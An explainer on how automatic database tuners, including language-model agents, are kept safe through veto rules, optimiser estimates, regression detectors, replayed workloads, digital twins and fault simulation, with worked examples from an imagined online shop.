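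Longer intervals also mean slower reactions. OnlineTune examines the workload at the start of each interval and keeps its chosen setting until the end. The design allows this delay because it assumes that real workloads change gradually, but a flash sale at the shop could multiply the number of orders within a minute. OnlineTune is also not designed to handle anomalies, such as a full disk or a cyberattack.

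Finally, the floor covers only one performance measure. A floor on throughput does not stop response times from rising, and it does not protect committed data.

### When the tuner relaxes its own rules

OnlineTune can override its veto rules because they do not learn from results and can exclude the best configuration. MysqlTuner, which relies on such rules alone, got stuck at mediocre settings, and OnlineTune outperformed it by 10.1–19.7%. The usual advice for MySQL is to give the main cache 70–80% of memory, but in one test the tuner from *Why Database Manuals Are Not Enough* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) got better performance with about 50%.

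OnlineTune counts how often each rule forbids a configuration that the model recommends. When the count reaches a threshold, OnlineTune ignores the rule for one trial. It never ignores two rules at once. If performance stays above the floor, the trial counts as evidence against the rule. After enough of these trials, OnlineTune relaxes the rule, for example by widening the range it allows.

A three-minute trial may not include the conditions the rule was meant for. Suppose a rule limits the shop's cache to 10 GB and the model keeps recommending 12 GB. On a quiet afternoon few connections are open, so the larger cache fits in memory and every trial succeeds. The tuner then relaxes the rule, and on the next busy day the database runs out of memory.

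OnlineTune's tests were unlikely to reveal this problem. They ran the two transaction workloads with no limit on how fast requests arrived, so every trial took place under heavy load. A production database has quiet periods in which a dangerous setting can look safe.

The paper allows a higher threshold for rules that deserve more trust. An operator could set the threshold for the memory rule so high that the tuner never reaches it, while leaving rules of thumb open to revision.

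### What language-model tuners check

Before AgenticDB, the agent that changes both database knobs and operating-system parameters, applies a change, it runs a fixed set of checks that don't involve a language model. The checks reject parameters that do not exist, values outside the permitted range or the hardware's limits, and combinations on a list of known conflicts. In one test, the language model proposed weakening the isolation between concurrent transactions. The checks rejected this because it would have changed the meaning of the benchmark's transactions as well as their speed. The rejection took less than a hundredth of a second and saved about 90 seconds of testing.

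AgenticDB runs a benchmark after applying a change. In one case, the language model proposed reducing the detail in PostgreSQL's log while leaving on a feature that depends on that detail. Yang and colleagues cite this incompatibility as a reason tuners need validation, but the proposal passed validation and PostgreSQL then failed to restart. AgenticDB's repair step found the cause in the error log and fixed it, but a production database would have been down in the meantime.

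AgenticDB runs each valid configuration to measure whether it is slower than the current one, without predicting this first, so it offers no bound on performance.

PerfEvolve, the agentic tuner for PostgreSQL, relies on measurements made in advance. Lin and colleagues ran about 11,000 benchmark tests, many of them changing one knob at a time, and recorded a "safe range" for each important knob. When they gave GPTuner these ranges instead of the ones it takes from manuals, its share of valid trials rose to 100%, from 68–81% depending on the workload.

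But Lin and colleagues define "safe" loosely. A value is safe if the database does not crash or lose more than 50% of its throughput, so a setting that cut the throughput of the shop's database by 40% would qualify. They also found the ranges by changing each knob separately, and values that work well separately can work badly together. When they combined the best individual values for the cache and for the timing of disk writes, throughput fell by 13.4%.

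The ranges also depend on the hardware. Lin and colleagues measured them on small virtual machines and then used them on a 192-core server. On a write-heavy workload, GPTuner's result was 10.6% worse than PostgreSQL's defaults, compared with a 56.4% loss without the ranges. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that PerfEvolve cannot guarantee correct results if the workload drifts, and that the agent may misread noisy measurements.

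*Why Database Manuals Are Not Enough* presents SysInsight, a tuner that uses a language model to work out from MySQL's source code what each setting does, then tests these ideas and turns them into rules. Each rule has a confidence score, the share of past uses in which it improved performance. One rule for enlarging the cache scores 0.87, so it failed to help in 13% of past uses. The score does not measure how much performance fell, if at all, in those cases.

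In sessions of 20 trials, SysInsight tried only one setting worse than the default on each of two workloads. But Zhang and colleagues used MySQL's own defaults as the baseline, which is an easier standard than the administrators' settings in OnlineTune's tests. Zhang, Yang, Lin and their respective colleagues all left OnlineTune out of their comparisons, so it is unclear whether the newer tuners are any safer than OnlineTune.

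An operator could add OnlineTune's lower-bound test to an agent and block any proposal that failed it, but this would probably make the agent much slower. AgenticDB begins by changing many knobs at once. This takes it far from any setting it has measured, where σ is large and the test would reject most proposals. AgenticDB reached its best configuration in about 12 minutes on one PostgreSQL workload. OnlineTune, which moves in small steps, took about seven and a half hours from MySQL's defaults to match the performance it reached when started from the administrators' settings.

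## Why predicted improvements can slow queries down

A tuner can try most knob settings within minutes, but building an index on a large table can take hours. Index tuners therefore usually rely on the query optimiser's what-if estimates for indexes they have not built. Microsoft researchers compared these estimates with real running times for more than a million pairs of query plans, and in thousands of cases the plan with the lower estimated cost ran much more slowly.

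### How the optimiser prices an index that does not exist

The optimiser first estimates how many rows each step of a plan will produce, using statistics such as how common each value in a column is. It then puts those row counts into a formula that estimates the work involved, such as reading from disk and comparing rows. It evaluates plans that use a hypothetical index in the same way, but the database cannot run those plans, so nothing corrects a wrong row count.

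Most of the slowdowns come from errors in the optimiser's row-count estimates. In *Still Asking*, Leis, Gubichev and colleagues (2025) look back at their 2015 experiments, which gave PostgreSQL's optimiser the true row counts for 113 queries on a film database. Most queries ran about as fast as they had with the optimiser's own estimates, but a substantial fraction ran dramatically faster. With those estimates, roughly 10% of the queries had not finished in a reasonable time. Changing the cost formula made much less difference. The paper quotes Guy Lohman, a veteran of query optimisation at IBM, who put the formula's error at 30% at most for a given row count, while the row counts could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

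Related columns are a common cause of wrong row estimates. Optimisers usually treat conditions on different columns as independent and multiply their frequencies. Leis and colleagues give the example of a search for cars with the model "Accord" and the make "Honda". Every Accord is a Honda, so the make condition removes no rows, but the optimiser still lowers its estimate. Such errors grow quickly as a query joins more tables.

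### How a low row count makes a slow plan look cheap

Suppose the shop has 200,000 customers, of whom 1% live in Paris and 4% live in France. Staff ask for all orders from customers whose city is Paris and whose country is France. The optimiser multiplies the two frequencies and estimates 200,000 × 0.01 × 0.04 = 80 customers. But all the shop's Paris customers live in France, so the actual number is 2,000.

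The database can match customers to orders in two ways. A hash join puts the customers in a lookup table in memory and reads the whole orders table once, which takes 5 seconds for 80 customers or 2,000. A nested-loop join takes the customers one at a time and looks up each one's orders. Without a suitable index, every lookup would mean reading the whole orders table, so the optimiser picks the hash join. With the index on customer and order date that the tuner has proposed, a lookup takes 20 milliseconds:

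| | Hash join | Nested-loop join with the new index |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate, for 80 customers | 5 s | 1.6 s |
| Actual time, for 2,000 customers | 5 s | 40 s |

In the what-if estimate, the index makes the query three times faster, but the real index makes it eight times slower. The optimiser's estimated row count was just as wrong before the tuner added the index, but it did no harm while the hash join was the only sensible plan. This fits Leis and colleagues' finding that wrong row counts slow queries down more when the database has more indexes.

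The nested-loop join is still faster than the hash join for groups of fewer than 250 customers. For a village with five customers, it would take a tenth of a second.

### How often the predictions fail

*AI Meets AI* (Ding, Das and colleagues, 2019) compared randomly sampled pairs of plans for the same query, drawn from standard benchmarks and several customers' workloads. In about 20–30% of pairs, the plan that the optimiser had estimated would need fewer resources used more processor time than the other. Several plans with estimates 2–10 times lower than the alternative used at least twice as much processor time.

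Operators want to forbid such query regressions. Ding and colleagues write the rule as cost(Q, C) ≤ (1 + λ) × cost(Q, C₀), where Q is any query, C₀ is the current set of indexes, C is the proposed set and λ is the slowdown the operator will tolerate, for instance 20%. Before building the proposed indexes, a tuner has to apply this rule to predicted costs. If the predictions come from the optimiser, the same error that made an index look beneficial also makes it appear to satisfy the rule.

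A much larger study followed from Microsoft Research. Wu, Dutt and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning*, ran SQL Server's index tuner on 14 workloads, ten of them from real customers. They counted a regression when a query took at least 50% longer, and they tested three ways of tuning:

- One-shot: the tuner recommends all its indexes for a query at once.
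- Incremental: the tuner adds one index at a time until it has no more to recommend.
- Evolutionary: the researchers compare different subsets of the recommended indexes, as if an operator were dropping and replacing indexes over time. They kept only pairs in which the optimiser rated the new subset as no more costly than the old one.

| Way of tuning | Pairs of plans | Regressions | Total time before | Total time after |
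|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 724 | 46 (6.4%) | 5.44 h | 2.88 h |
| Incremental | 988 | 101 (10.2%) | 11.12 h | 15.10 h |
| Evolutionary | 1,168,259 | 86,966 (7.4%) | 7,277 h | 4,559 h |

These rates are lower than the 20–30% in *AI Meets AI*, partly because only slowdowns of at least 50% counted. The 1.2 million pairs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because nearly all of them are different index combinations for the same few hundred queries.

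One-shot tuning cut total time by 47%, but most of the saving came from a single customer's workload, which fell from 2.43 hours to 0.29. Total time for the other 13 workloads fell by about 14%, and three of them became slower.

In incremental tuning, the total running time of one customer's workload rose 52.5%, from 8.73 hours to 13.32, although only 20 of its 140 steps were regressions. These totals count a query again each time it gets another index. Eight of those regressions together went from about 8 minutes to 3.3 hours. The other workloads together became about 25% faster. On the film-database benchmark, 14% of steps also regressed, but total time fell by 22%, so an operator who looked only at the share of steps that regressed would have seen little difference between the two workloads.

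On the film-database benchmark, which Leis and colleagues created for their 2015 experiments, the poor results came in the evolutionary test instead, where 29% of the pairs were regressions and total time rose by 83%. A set of indexes that works well can therefore become harmful when an operator removes some of them to save space, even if the optimiser rates the smaller set as an improvement.

### What changes inside the plan

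Wu and colleagues traced many of the worst regressions to a few simple changes in the plan. They attribute 28 of the 147 one-shot and incremental regressions to these changes, and in 23 of the 28 the new plan contains a slow nested-loop join that the old plan did not. They report that these changes cover most of the significant regressions, but do not claim the list is complete.

In some cases the join looks up rows directly in the new index, as in the shop's example. For one customer's query, the optimiser estimated that such a lookup would fetch 52,900 rows, but it fetched 4.4 million. In other cases, the new index serves a different part of the plan and slows the query indirectly. For one query, an index on one table lowered the estimated cost of a chain of nested-loop joins. The optimiser expected the chain to return two rows, but it returned 81,500, and this part of the query took 53.8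 seconds instead of 11.8. The new plan also read one table with a single thread, where the old plan had used 40.

The remaining regressions occurred because the new plans dropped a step that had reduced the number of rows to process. A database can sometimes add up rows before joining tables, which leaves fewer rows to join. In one benchmark query, the new plan joined first. The optimiser estimated that this would leave 19,800 rows to add up, but it left 537 million, and the query's running time rose from about half a second to 49 seconds. Another customer's query lost a filter that had discarded most rows early. The optimiser had overestimated the number of matching rows, so the filter no longer seemed worthwhile.

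The overestimate came from new statistics. SQL Server updates statistics when it creates an index, and its tuner also recommends extra statistics, so adding an index can change the query plan even when the index itself is of no use. To separate the effects, Wu and colleagues created the new statistics without the indexes. Several workloads improved, but others became much slower.

This can also give the tuner the wrong baseline. For the query with the 4.4 million rows, the new statistics alone led the optimiser to choose a plan even slower than the one with the new index. The tuner compared its proposal with that slower plan, which had never run in production, and recorded an improvement. In fact, the index made the query slower than it was with the plan customers were using.

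### Checking a new plan against old row counts

The database already knows some of the true row counts, because it has run the old plan. Wu and colleagues built a detector that uses them before anyone creates the index:

1. Find a nested-loop join that is in the new plan but not in the old one, and that accounts for more than 10% of the new plan's estimated cost. Skip the fastest tenth of the workload's queries.
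2. Look in the old plan for the same two inputs to that join. For each, divide the actual row count by the estimated one. If the result is below 1, or the old plan has no match, use 1.
3. Multiply the estimated cost of the lookups, and of the join itself, by both ratios.
4. If the old plan has an equivalent join, correct its cost too.
5. Predict a regression if the new plan now costs more than the old one.

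In the old plan for the shop's query, the estimate was 80 Paris customers and the actual number was 2,000, a ratio of 25. The estimate for orders was correct, so its ratio is 1. With these corrections, the lookups would take 1.6 × 25 = 40 seconds. The hash join would still take about 5 seconds, because most of its time goes on reading the orders table once. The detector compares the two times and blocks the index.

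A simpler rule that banned new nested-loop joins would lose most of the benefit of indexing. In the extended version of their paper, Wu and colleagues describe a benchmark query in which a nested-loop join used an index instead of reading the whole of an 8-million-row table. This cut the key part of the query from 0.56 to 0.011 seconds, even though the optimiser had underestimated the join's output by a factor of four.

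They compared the detector with three learned ones, including the classifier from *AI Meets AI*, which Ding and colleagues trained on past executions to predict which of two plans needs fewer resources to run. They trained each learned detector on 13 workloads and tested it on the fourteenth. Two of them caught no regressions in almost all cases, but still had high accuracy, the share of correct predictions. Regressions are so rare that a program that always answered "no regression" would be right for 94% of the one-shot queries.

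The *AI Meets AI* classifier did catch some. In one-shot tuning, however, the new detector beat it on eight of the 14 workloads, both on accuracy and on the F1 score, which combines the share of regressions caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The time saved matters more to an operator:

| Choice of plan | Film benchmark, one-shot | One customer's workload, incremental |
|---|---|---|
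| Always the new plan | 33% | 14.3% |
| *AI Meets AI* classifier | 40% | 15.3% |
| Detector with old row counts | 53% | 41.5% |
| Perfect foresight | 59% | 41.8% |

The comparison puts the learned detectors at a disadvantage. Ding and colleagues designed theirs to retrain on each database's own history, which this test withheld, and none of the three used the true row counts. The new detector looks only for expensive nested-loop joins, and it misses errors in parts of the new plan that have no counterpart in the old one. It can also raise false alarms when it corrects the new plan's cost but finds nothing to correct in the old one. Its default version left avoidable losses in the most damaging case, the customer workload that incremental tuning had slowed by 52.5%, where better thresholds and complete row counts would both have improved its results.

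### Language models and the optimiser's estimates

A language model can propose indexes without searching for the lowest estimated cost. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5 five times for indexes for each of 127 queries, giving it the query, the tables' structure and the current plan, including the optimiser's estimated rows and costs. They then built the recommended indexes and compared the measured query times with those achieved using the indexes from SQL Server's own tuner. The best of the five answers beat the tuner's by at least 20% for 31% of queries.

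But an operator who asks GPT-5 only once can't pick the best of five answers. With the first answer, 26% of queries ran more than 5% faster than with the tuner's, and over half ran more than 5% slower. On one standard benchmark, the worst of the five answers didn't beat the tuner's for any query, and on other workloads some of the worst answers made queries exceed the five-minute time limit. The tuner gives the same answer every time. Newer models may vary less than GPT-5, which dates from 2025.

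The model also failed to prioritise the most important query when the prompt contained several. One query took up about 60% of a customer's workload. When the prompt contained only that query, about half of GPT-5's answers matched or beat the tuner's. With four queries in the prompt, fewer than 5% did.

Where GPT-5's indexes were faster, the optimiser had consistently rated them as more expensive:

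| Query | Tuner's estimated cost | Tuner's time | GPT-5's estimated cost | GPT-5's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer D, query 4 | 1,402 | 134.3 s | 3,768 | 19.2 s |
| Customer M, query 19 | 2,934 | 12.5 s | 12,089 | 1.5 s |
| Customer R, query 22 | 34 | 111.3 s | 41 | 4.3 s |

This pattern arises partly because the tuner searches for the set of indexes with the lowest estimate it can find, so other sets will usually have higher estimates. But the running times show that relying on estimates can lead the tuner to reject good indexes as well as choose bad ones. Customer R's query took about 10 seconds before any tuning, so the tuner's choice made it roughly ten times slower.

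Wang and colleagues then added GPT-5's indexes to the tuner's list of candidates. This gave the tuner more good options, but it still chose among them by estimated cost. Of the 127 queries, 30 became at least 5% faster than with the tuner's original choice, 44 became at least 5% slower, and 53 changed by less than 5%. When the tuner handled whole workloads, the results ranged from 55% better to 87% worse. As with any choice among noisy predictions, adding candidates also raises the chance that a large estimation error determines which one is chosen.

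If a tuner proposes an index because of the optimiser's estimate, checking that estimate again adds almost no protection. A language model's proposal depends less on the estimate, so checking it against the estimate can reveal some mistakes, such as an index that the optimiser would never use, but not an index that the optimiser would use in a way that slows queries down.

PlanetScale, a company that hosts databases, uses a check of this kind. According to Hazen's *AI-Powered Postgres index suggestions*, a language model proposes indexes for queries that read many more rows than they return. The system then creates each index hypothetically and discards it unless PostgreSQL's estimates show a substantial improvement for at least one of the queries it is meant to help. PlanetScale's *How we use AI* says the process runs on every database each night. The shop's index on customer and date could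 pass this check because it helps the order-history page, even if the Paris query is never tested. PlanetScale suggests the index to the customer but doesn't build it, so a person can still test it first.

### Why tuners still need estimates

There are too many candidate indexes to remedy this by building each one and timing the queries. If the shop's orders table has 20 columns, it could have 20 different one-column indexes and 380 two-column ones, since the order of the columns matters. At ten minutes each, building all 400 would take nearly three days, and the tuner would not yet have tried any combinations of indexes. Hypothetical indexes can be created almost instantly, whereas real builds can take hours, according to *Joe 0.6.0 supports hypothetical indexes*, a release note for a PostgreSQL testing tool.

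Even a short list is slow to test. When Wang and colleagues built and timed the indexes recommended by the tuner and by five runs of GPT-5, the testing often took much longer than the tuning, mostly because the indexes took so long to create.

More accurate row-count estimates would help, but they have proved hard to get. Learned estimators are more accurate on benchmarks, but Leis and colleagues report that industry has not widely adopted them because they take a lot of resources to train, adapt poorly to changing data and can behave unpredictably. Raising every estimate wouldn't work either, because optimisers' estimates tend to be too low on the film benchmark as the number of joins grows, but too high on a newer one.

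Estimates are also right often enough to be useful for screening. In one-shot tuning, 94% of queries did not regress, and an operator can drop an index that turns out to be bad, as Microsoft's cloud service did with about 11% of the indexes it had created automatically. Kane's *Introducing Dexter, the Automatic Indexer for Postgres* (2017) describes a cautious way to use estimates. Dexter creates hypothetical indexes, keeps those that the optimiser uses and that significantly lower the estimated cost, and by default only logs them. The shop could similarly use estimates to reduce 400 candidates to five, then check the estimates for those five against row counts from past runs, or build the indexes on a copy of the database and time the queries.

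## Testing on copies, replayed workloads and digital twins

Once the shop has cut 400 candidate indexes to five, it has few enough to test properly. The tests range from an automatic check that takes milliseconds to a second copy of the whole system running on live traffic. More realistic tests generally catch more problems but need more resources, and even the best leave out part of what happens in production.

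### From dry runs to mirrored traffic

A dry run examines a proposed change without running any queries. What-if estimates and AgenticDB's rule-based checks are both examples. AgenticDB's checks reject impossible values and compare the language model's description of how to apply a change with the database's own information about the setting. Yang and colleagues' system returns failed proposals to the language model for revision. A dry run uses almost no resources, but it cannot measure how a change affects speed.

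A simulator replaces the database with a model that predicts its behaviour. A digital twin is a simulator kept up to date with regular measurements from a live system. In *Aether* (2026), for example, AI agents use a twin to test changes to a computer network. Measurements from the live network periodically update a map of it, and the testing tools work on snapshots of the current and proposed networks. A simulator can also create conditions that nobody would want in production, such as a disk failure during a sale. Most of the effort goes into building the model and keeping it accurate.

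Tests on a copy use the real database software. *EMIT* (2024) describes a tuner that tries settings on a clone with the same hardware and software as the production database, using synthetic queries. Such queries may not resemble the real ones. *Redbench* (2025) reports that 22% of the filters in a standard analytical benchmark are on text, compared with 58% in Snowflake's real workloads. Production traffic also has bursts, idle periods and a changing balance between reads and writes. The *Redbench* experiments included a simple generator that matched production's total number of queries and overall balance of reads and writes, but not how often queries repeat. A tuner tested on such a workload could misjudge the benefit of storing results for reuse, which is greater when queries repeat more often.

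Workload replay runs recorded production queries against a copy of the production database. *AIM* (2026), which presents an automatic index manager, uses a replay tool called MyShadow to catch serious slowdowns that appear only in a production-like environment. MyShadow can save money by replaying a sample of the queries on a sample of the data. *On Enhancing Root Cause Analysis with SQL Summaries* (2024), a study of SAP's HANA database, reports that replay also brings recording costs, legal questions and false alarms. Queries that ran concurrently in production may interleave differently on the copy, and the recording tool may lack some features. As a result, a single replay can produce up to a million failures, which SAP sorts by cause using machine learning.

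Mirroring sends each live request to a second system as well as to production, and discards the second system's answers. In *Closing the verification loop*, Keles, Menon and colleagues at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, had an AI agent write a replacement for the in-memory database Redis. After several layers of testing, they gave it the same workload as a Redis cluster in a staging environment. Response times were similar, but the replacement used eight times as much memory, partly because it reserved memory in a way that suited a benchmark. The agent then cut the replacement's memory use by 87%, to about the same level as Redis.

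A mirrored system has to be large enough to handle the full load. The operator also has to isolate it from external systems, or a shop's customers could receive two confirmation emails and pay twice.

| Test | What runs | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | Rules and estimates, but no queries | Very small |
| Simulator or digital twin | A model of the system | Building the model and keeping it accurate |
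| Copy with replay | The real software, on copied data and recorded queries | Storage, recording, running time, privacy controls |
| Mirrored traffic | The real software, on live requests | A second system for as long as the test lasts |

### Digital twins as mandatory gates

In 2026, some network and data-centre engineers proposed that every automated change should have to pass a test on a digital twin first. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) separates two parts of this check, predicting what an action is likely to do and deciding whether the system should be allowed to take it under current conditions. For example, a twin of the shop's database might predict that a 12 GB cache will leave 200 MB of memory free on a busy day, but someone still has to decide whether 200 MB is enough.

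*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (Cruzes, 2026) describes a controller that moves computing jobs between data centres. An optimiser proposes where to run the jobs, and a digital twin simulates the effects on power, temperature, network delay and compliance with policy. If the twin predicts a violation, the optimiser must rule out that configuration and try again. Cruzes concludes that the infrastructure is "never exposed to an unvalidated action". *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) adds a validation certificate. The software that carries out changes refuses any action without one, and the certificate expires if the infrastructure changes before the action starts.

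A detailed twin can catch problems that a simpler optimiser misses, such as equipment overheating during the change to a new configuration that is itself safe. Similarly, an index might slow the shop down during the build but be harmless afterwards.

The claim about unvalidated actions can be true if nobody can bypass the certificate check. But "validated" only means that the twin predicted no violation. Suppose 1% of proposals are harmful and the twin detects 80% of those. Out of 10,000 proposals, 100 would be harmful, and 20 of those would still receive certificates. Cruzes's listed contributions do not include a measurement of how often a twin would miss a harmful action.

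Letting the optimiser retry after each rejection makes the twin more likely to pass a harmful change. Suppose every available change is harmful, and the twin has a 5% chance of wrongly passing each one. If those errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. An operator can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts. Cruzes's design hands the decision to a person when the system can find no valid action.

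Ko and Lin (2026), in *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions*, built and tested a gate of this kind for four simulated production lines on which robots sort surgical instruments. A language model turns an operator's request into precise requirements and proposes several plans. A digital twin simulates the plans, and the operator decides whether to adopt the best one. The workflow behaved as expected in 18 of 28 test cases. It caught seven of eight invalid inputs and rejected two batches of plans that were too slow. But the language model mistranslated one rule about priorities, and the wrong rule reached the simulation. A more accurate twin would not have prevented this, because it would still have simulated the wrong rule. Ko and Lin have yet to test how well the twin matches physical equipment.

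### When the copy is out of date

A copy goes out of date as the production database changes. Suppose the shop cloned its database in January, when the orders table took up 3 GB, and the table has since grown to 6 GB. The tuner now proposes dropping an index. On the clone, the whole table fits in the 4 GB cache, so queries are fast even without the index and the test passes. In production, a query that reads the whole table has to fetch at least a third of it from disk, so the same queries become slow.

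Recorded workloads also become outdated, as the OnlineTune study showed when the mix of transactions shifted. A digital twin becomes outdated if its measurements arrive late or if nobody records a change in equipment. Cruzes calls the growing mismatch between the twin and the real system "model drift" and warns that operators may rely on an inaccurate twin without knowing it. When a measurement is too old, Cruzes's controller uses a forecast, assumes a cautious value or stops optimising until new data arrive, depending on how critical the measurement is.

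Expiring certificates help with changes between the test and the action, including those made by another controller, but only if the system detects the changes. If the shop's twin never measures the size of the orders table, the table can double without invalidating any certificate.

### Recorded traffic does not react

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) examined a similar problem for self-driving cars in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies of differences between simulation and real driving. Braking changes what the sensors see next in a "closed-loop" test, but not in a replayed recording. The two kinds of test can give different results about which situations cause failures. A simulation gives false confidence when it is easier than real driving, and false alarms when it produces failures that would not happen on the road.

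A replayed workload stays the same however the database responds. Suppose an online shop replays 100 requests a second, and under a new setting 20 of them exceed the shop's three-second time limit. The replay continues at 100 requests a second and records the slow requests. In production, the shop's website would resend those 20, so the database would receive 120 requests a second. The extra load would make more requests exceed the limit, and the website would resend those as well.

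Mirrored traffic has this weakness too. The requests come from real customers, but they see only the production system's responses, so they don't give up, click again or complain when the second system is slow.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

Retries can keep a system overloaded long after the original problem has gone. Engineers call this a metastable failure, a term that Bronson and colleagues introduced in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). In a simulation in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), a server's queue filled during a surge and was still not empty 600 seconds after the load dropped.

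*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism with a small model. A server can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. The sender resends any request that isn't answered within four steps. During a surge, the queue grows until requests wait longer than that. From then on, the sender sends each request at least twice, so at least 60 requests per step reach a server that can handle 35. The queue keeps growing after the surge ends, and the server spends much of its time on requests it has already answered.

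Testing the server and the retries separately would not reveal the problem, because the server clears any queue under normal load and retries recover lost requests when the server has spare capacity. In this model, waiting longer before each successive retry would prevent the failure. Handling new requests before retried ones would be even better, since it avoids the extra delay.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including at least four of Amazon Web Services' 15 major outages in a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures studied. About 45% of the triggers were undetected bugs or engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration change. The outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and one lasted three days. More recently, *Analyzing Metastable Failures* cites outages at OpenAI and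 Amazon Web Services as examples.

In one experiment, Huang and colleagues ran a MongoDB database on three servers and briefly took away most of the main server's processor capacity. Clients waited three seconds for an answer and retried up to four times.

| Requests per second | Processor capacity removed | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,200 | 78% | 10 s | Recovered |
| 6,200 | 80% | 9 s | Recovered |
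| 6,200 | 80% | 10 s | Did not recover |
| 4,200 | 80% | 10 s | Recovered |

In the run that failed, retries raised the load to about 20,000 requests a second, while successful requests fell by about 90%, to 600 a second. The researchers ran the workload for 500 seconds to rule out a late recovery.

An operator who tested this database at 4,200 requests a second would have seen it recover, and could have wrongly concluded that it would also recover at 6,200. Replaying only a sample of the queries to save money can therefore hide the failure by lowering the load. Running the full load without any disturbance would not reveal the failure either.

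Tuning for efficiency can make a system more vulnerable without changing its normal performance. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a separate cache that answers 90% of requests, the service can handle 3,000. If the cache fails, all 3,000 requests go to the database, ten times its capacity. A tuner using data only from normal operation might rate the database's capacity as exactly right.

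Testing for this on the live system is risky. At Twitter, a planned load test caused a metastable failure in a mature service. The service kept failing requests after engineers returned the load to its earlier level, and it did not meet its target again until they restarted it. Running such a test on a full-size copy, with simulated clients that retry, would be safer.

### Events missing from the recording

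A short recording can leave out jobs that run rarely, like the quarterly tax report that the shop's tuner missed. A one-month recording that starts on a random day has about a one-in-three chance of including a quarterly report. A one-week recording has about a one-in-four chance of including the last day of a month, when many companies send invoices and close their accounts.

More test runs do not fix this if they all replay the same kind of day. Suppose a change passes 300 independent runs without a fault. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the operator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit at this confidence level is 3/n after n clean runs. To show that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, the operator would need about 30,000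 clean runs.

The limit applies only to conditions like those in the test. If all 300 runs replay ordinary weekdays, and the change always fails on the last day of the month, it will fail on about 3.3% of days in production, more than three times the limit. The runs also have to be independent, so replaying the same Tuesday 300 times doesn't establish the limit.

Even a representative test can take too long to reveal very rare failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show with statistical confidence that a self-driving car causes no more deaths than human drivers. Simulation lets researchers create dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. The shop could likewise keep a list of its monthly, quarterly and yearly jobs and add them to every replay, though this would cover only the rare events that somebody remembers.

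Keles and colleagues use random faults to look for problems that nobody has thought of. They ran the real code of Helix, a data-streaming system written largely by AI agents, in a simulator that controls the clock and makes disks, networks and machines fail at random moments. One run exposed a bug that lost data when the disk failed at a particular point, because the system had removed records from memory before confirming that they were on disk. Each run takes about five seconds and can be repeated exactly, which makes bugs easier to fix. The Datadog team eventually did 10 million runs. If those runs were independent and all clean, the rule of thumb would put the failure rate below three in 10 million, but only for the kinds of fault the simulator can produce.

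### Effects outside the simulated boundary

A test can reproduce a database perfectly and still miss damage to the programs that depend on it. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions stopped most of the core traffic through Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors. The change was made by people, not by a tuner. In its post-mortem, Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage through four steps:

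1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers deployed a change that let users of a ClickHouse database see details of underlying tables to which they already had access. The aim was to control permissions and query limits more precisely.
2. Another program regularly asked the database for a list of columns, which it used to build a file for detecting bots. Its query did not specify which database to look in, so the answer now included duplicates from the underlying tables.
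3. The number of rows more than doubled, and the oversized file went out to machines across the whole network.
4. The software that handled traffic had room for 200 entries, far more than the usual 60 or so. The new file exceeded that limit, the software crashed and visitors saw error pages.

The database worked correctly throughout, so a test of the database alone would have shown the right permissions and a query that ran without error. Only a test that also included the program that wrote the file and the software that read it could have caught the problem.

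Introducing the change gradually did not contain the damage, because a file produced by any updated part of the database cluster went to the whole network. The query ran every five minutes and produced a good file if it ran on an old part, but a bad one if it ran on an updated part. The network therefore kept recovering and failing again, which made engineers suspect an attack. They had restored most traffic by 14:30, using an earlier version of the file, and all services by 17:06. In between, a backlog of login attempts and retries slowed the customers' control panel until engineers increased its capacity.

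A wider simulation would have a better chance of catching such effects, but it would cost more and would still leave some systems out. The shop could start by listing every program that reads its database, such as its accounting export and stock system, and running those programs against the test copy. The programs can also check their input before using it. After the outage, Cloudflare began work on checking its own configuration files as strictly as it checks user input. Such a check can stop a bad file even if nobody foresaw the change that produced it.

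### Choosing the best of many noisy predictions

Simulated trials use few resources, so a tuner can run many and keep the setting with the best result, but that result is often partly luck. Suppose the tuner tries 100 settings, none of which makes any difference, and the simulator's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%. About half of the settings will look like improvements. The largest of 100 such errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the best setting will appear to improve performance by about 12.5% on average.

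| Useless settings tried | Average apparent gain of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 16.2% |

A minimum gain of 10% is a weak requirement when many settings are tested. A single useless setting has only a 2.3% chance of meeting it, but with 100 useless settings, the chance that at least one does is about 90%.

If some of the settings do help, the winner's gain is exaggerated but partly real. Suppose true gains also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 5%. The best-looking of 100 settings will then appear to gain about 18%, and on average half of that gain will be real.

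Testing the winner again exposes this kind of luck if the errors are random, because the second test has a new error. It does not help if the error comes from the model itself. For example, if the shop's simulator leaves out the memory that sorts need, it will overrate large caches and the tuner will pick 12 GB. That setting will also pass a test on a digital twin built on the same model, and then a language model's review of the twin's report, because both checks depend on the same mistake. A simulator that takes its row counts from the query optimiser would similarly repeat the errors that make bad indexes look good.

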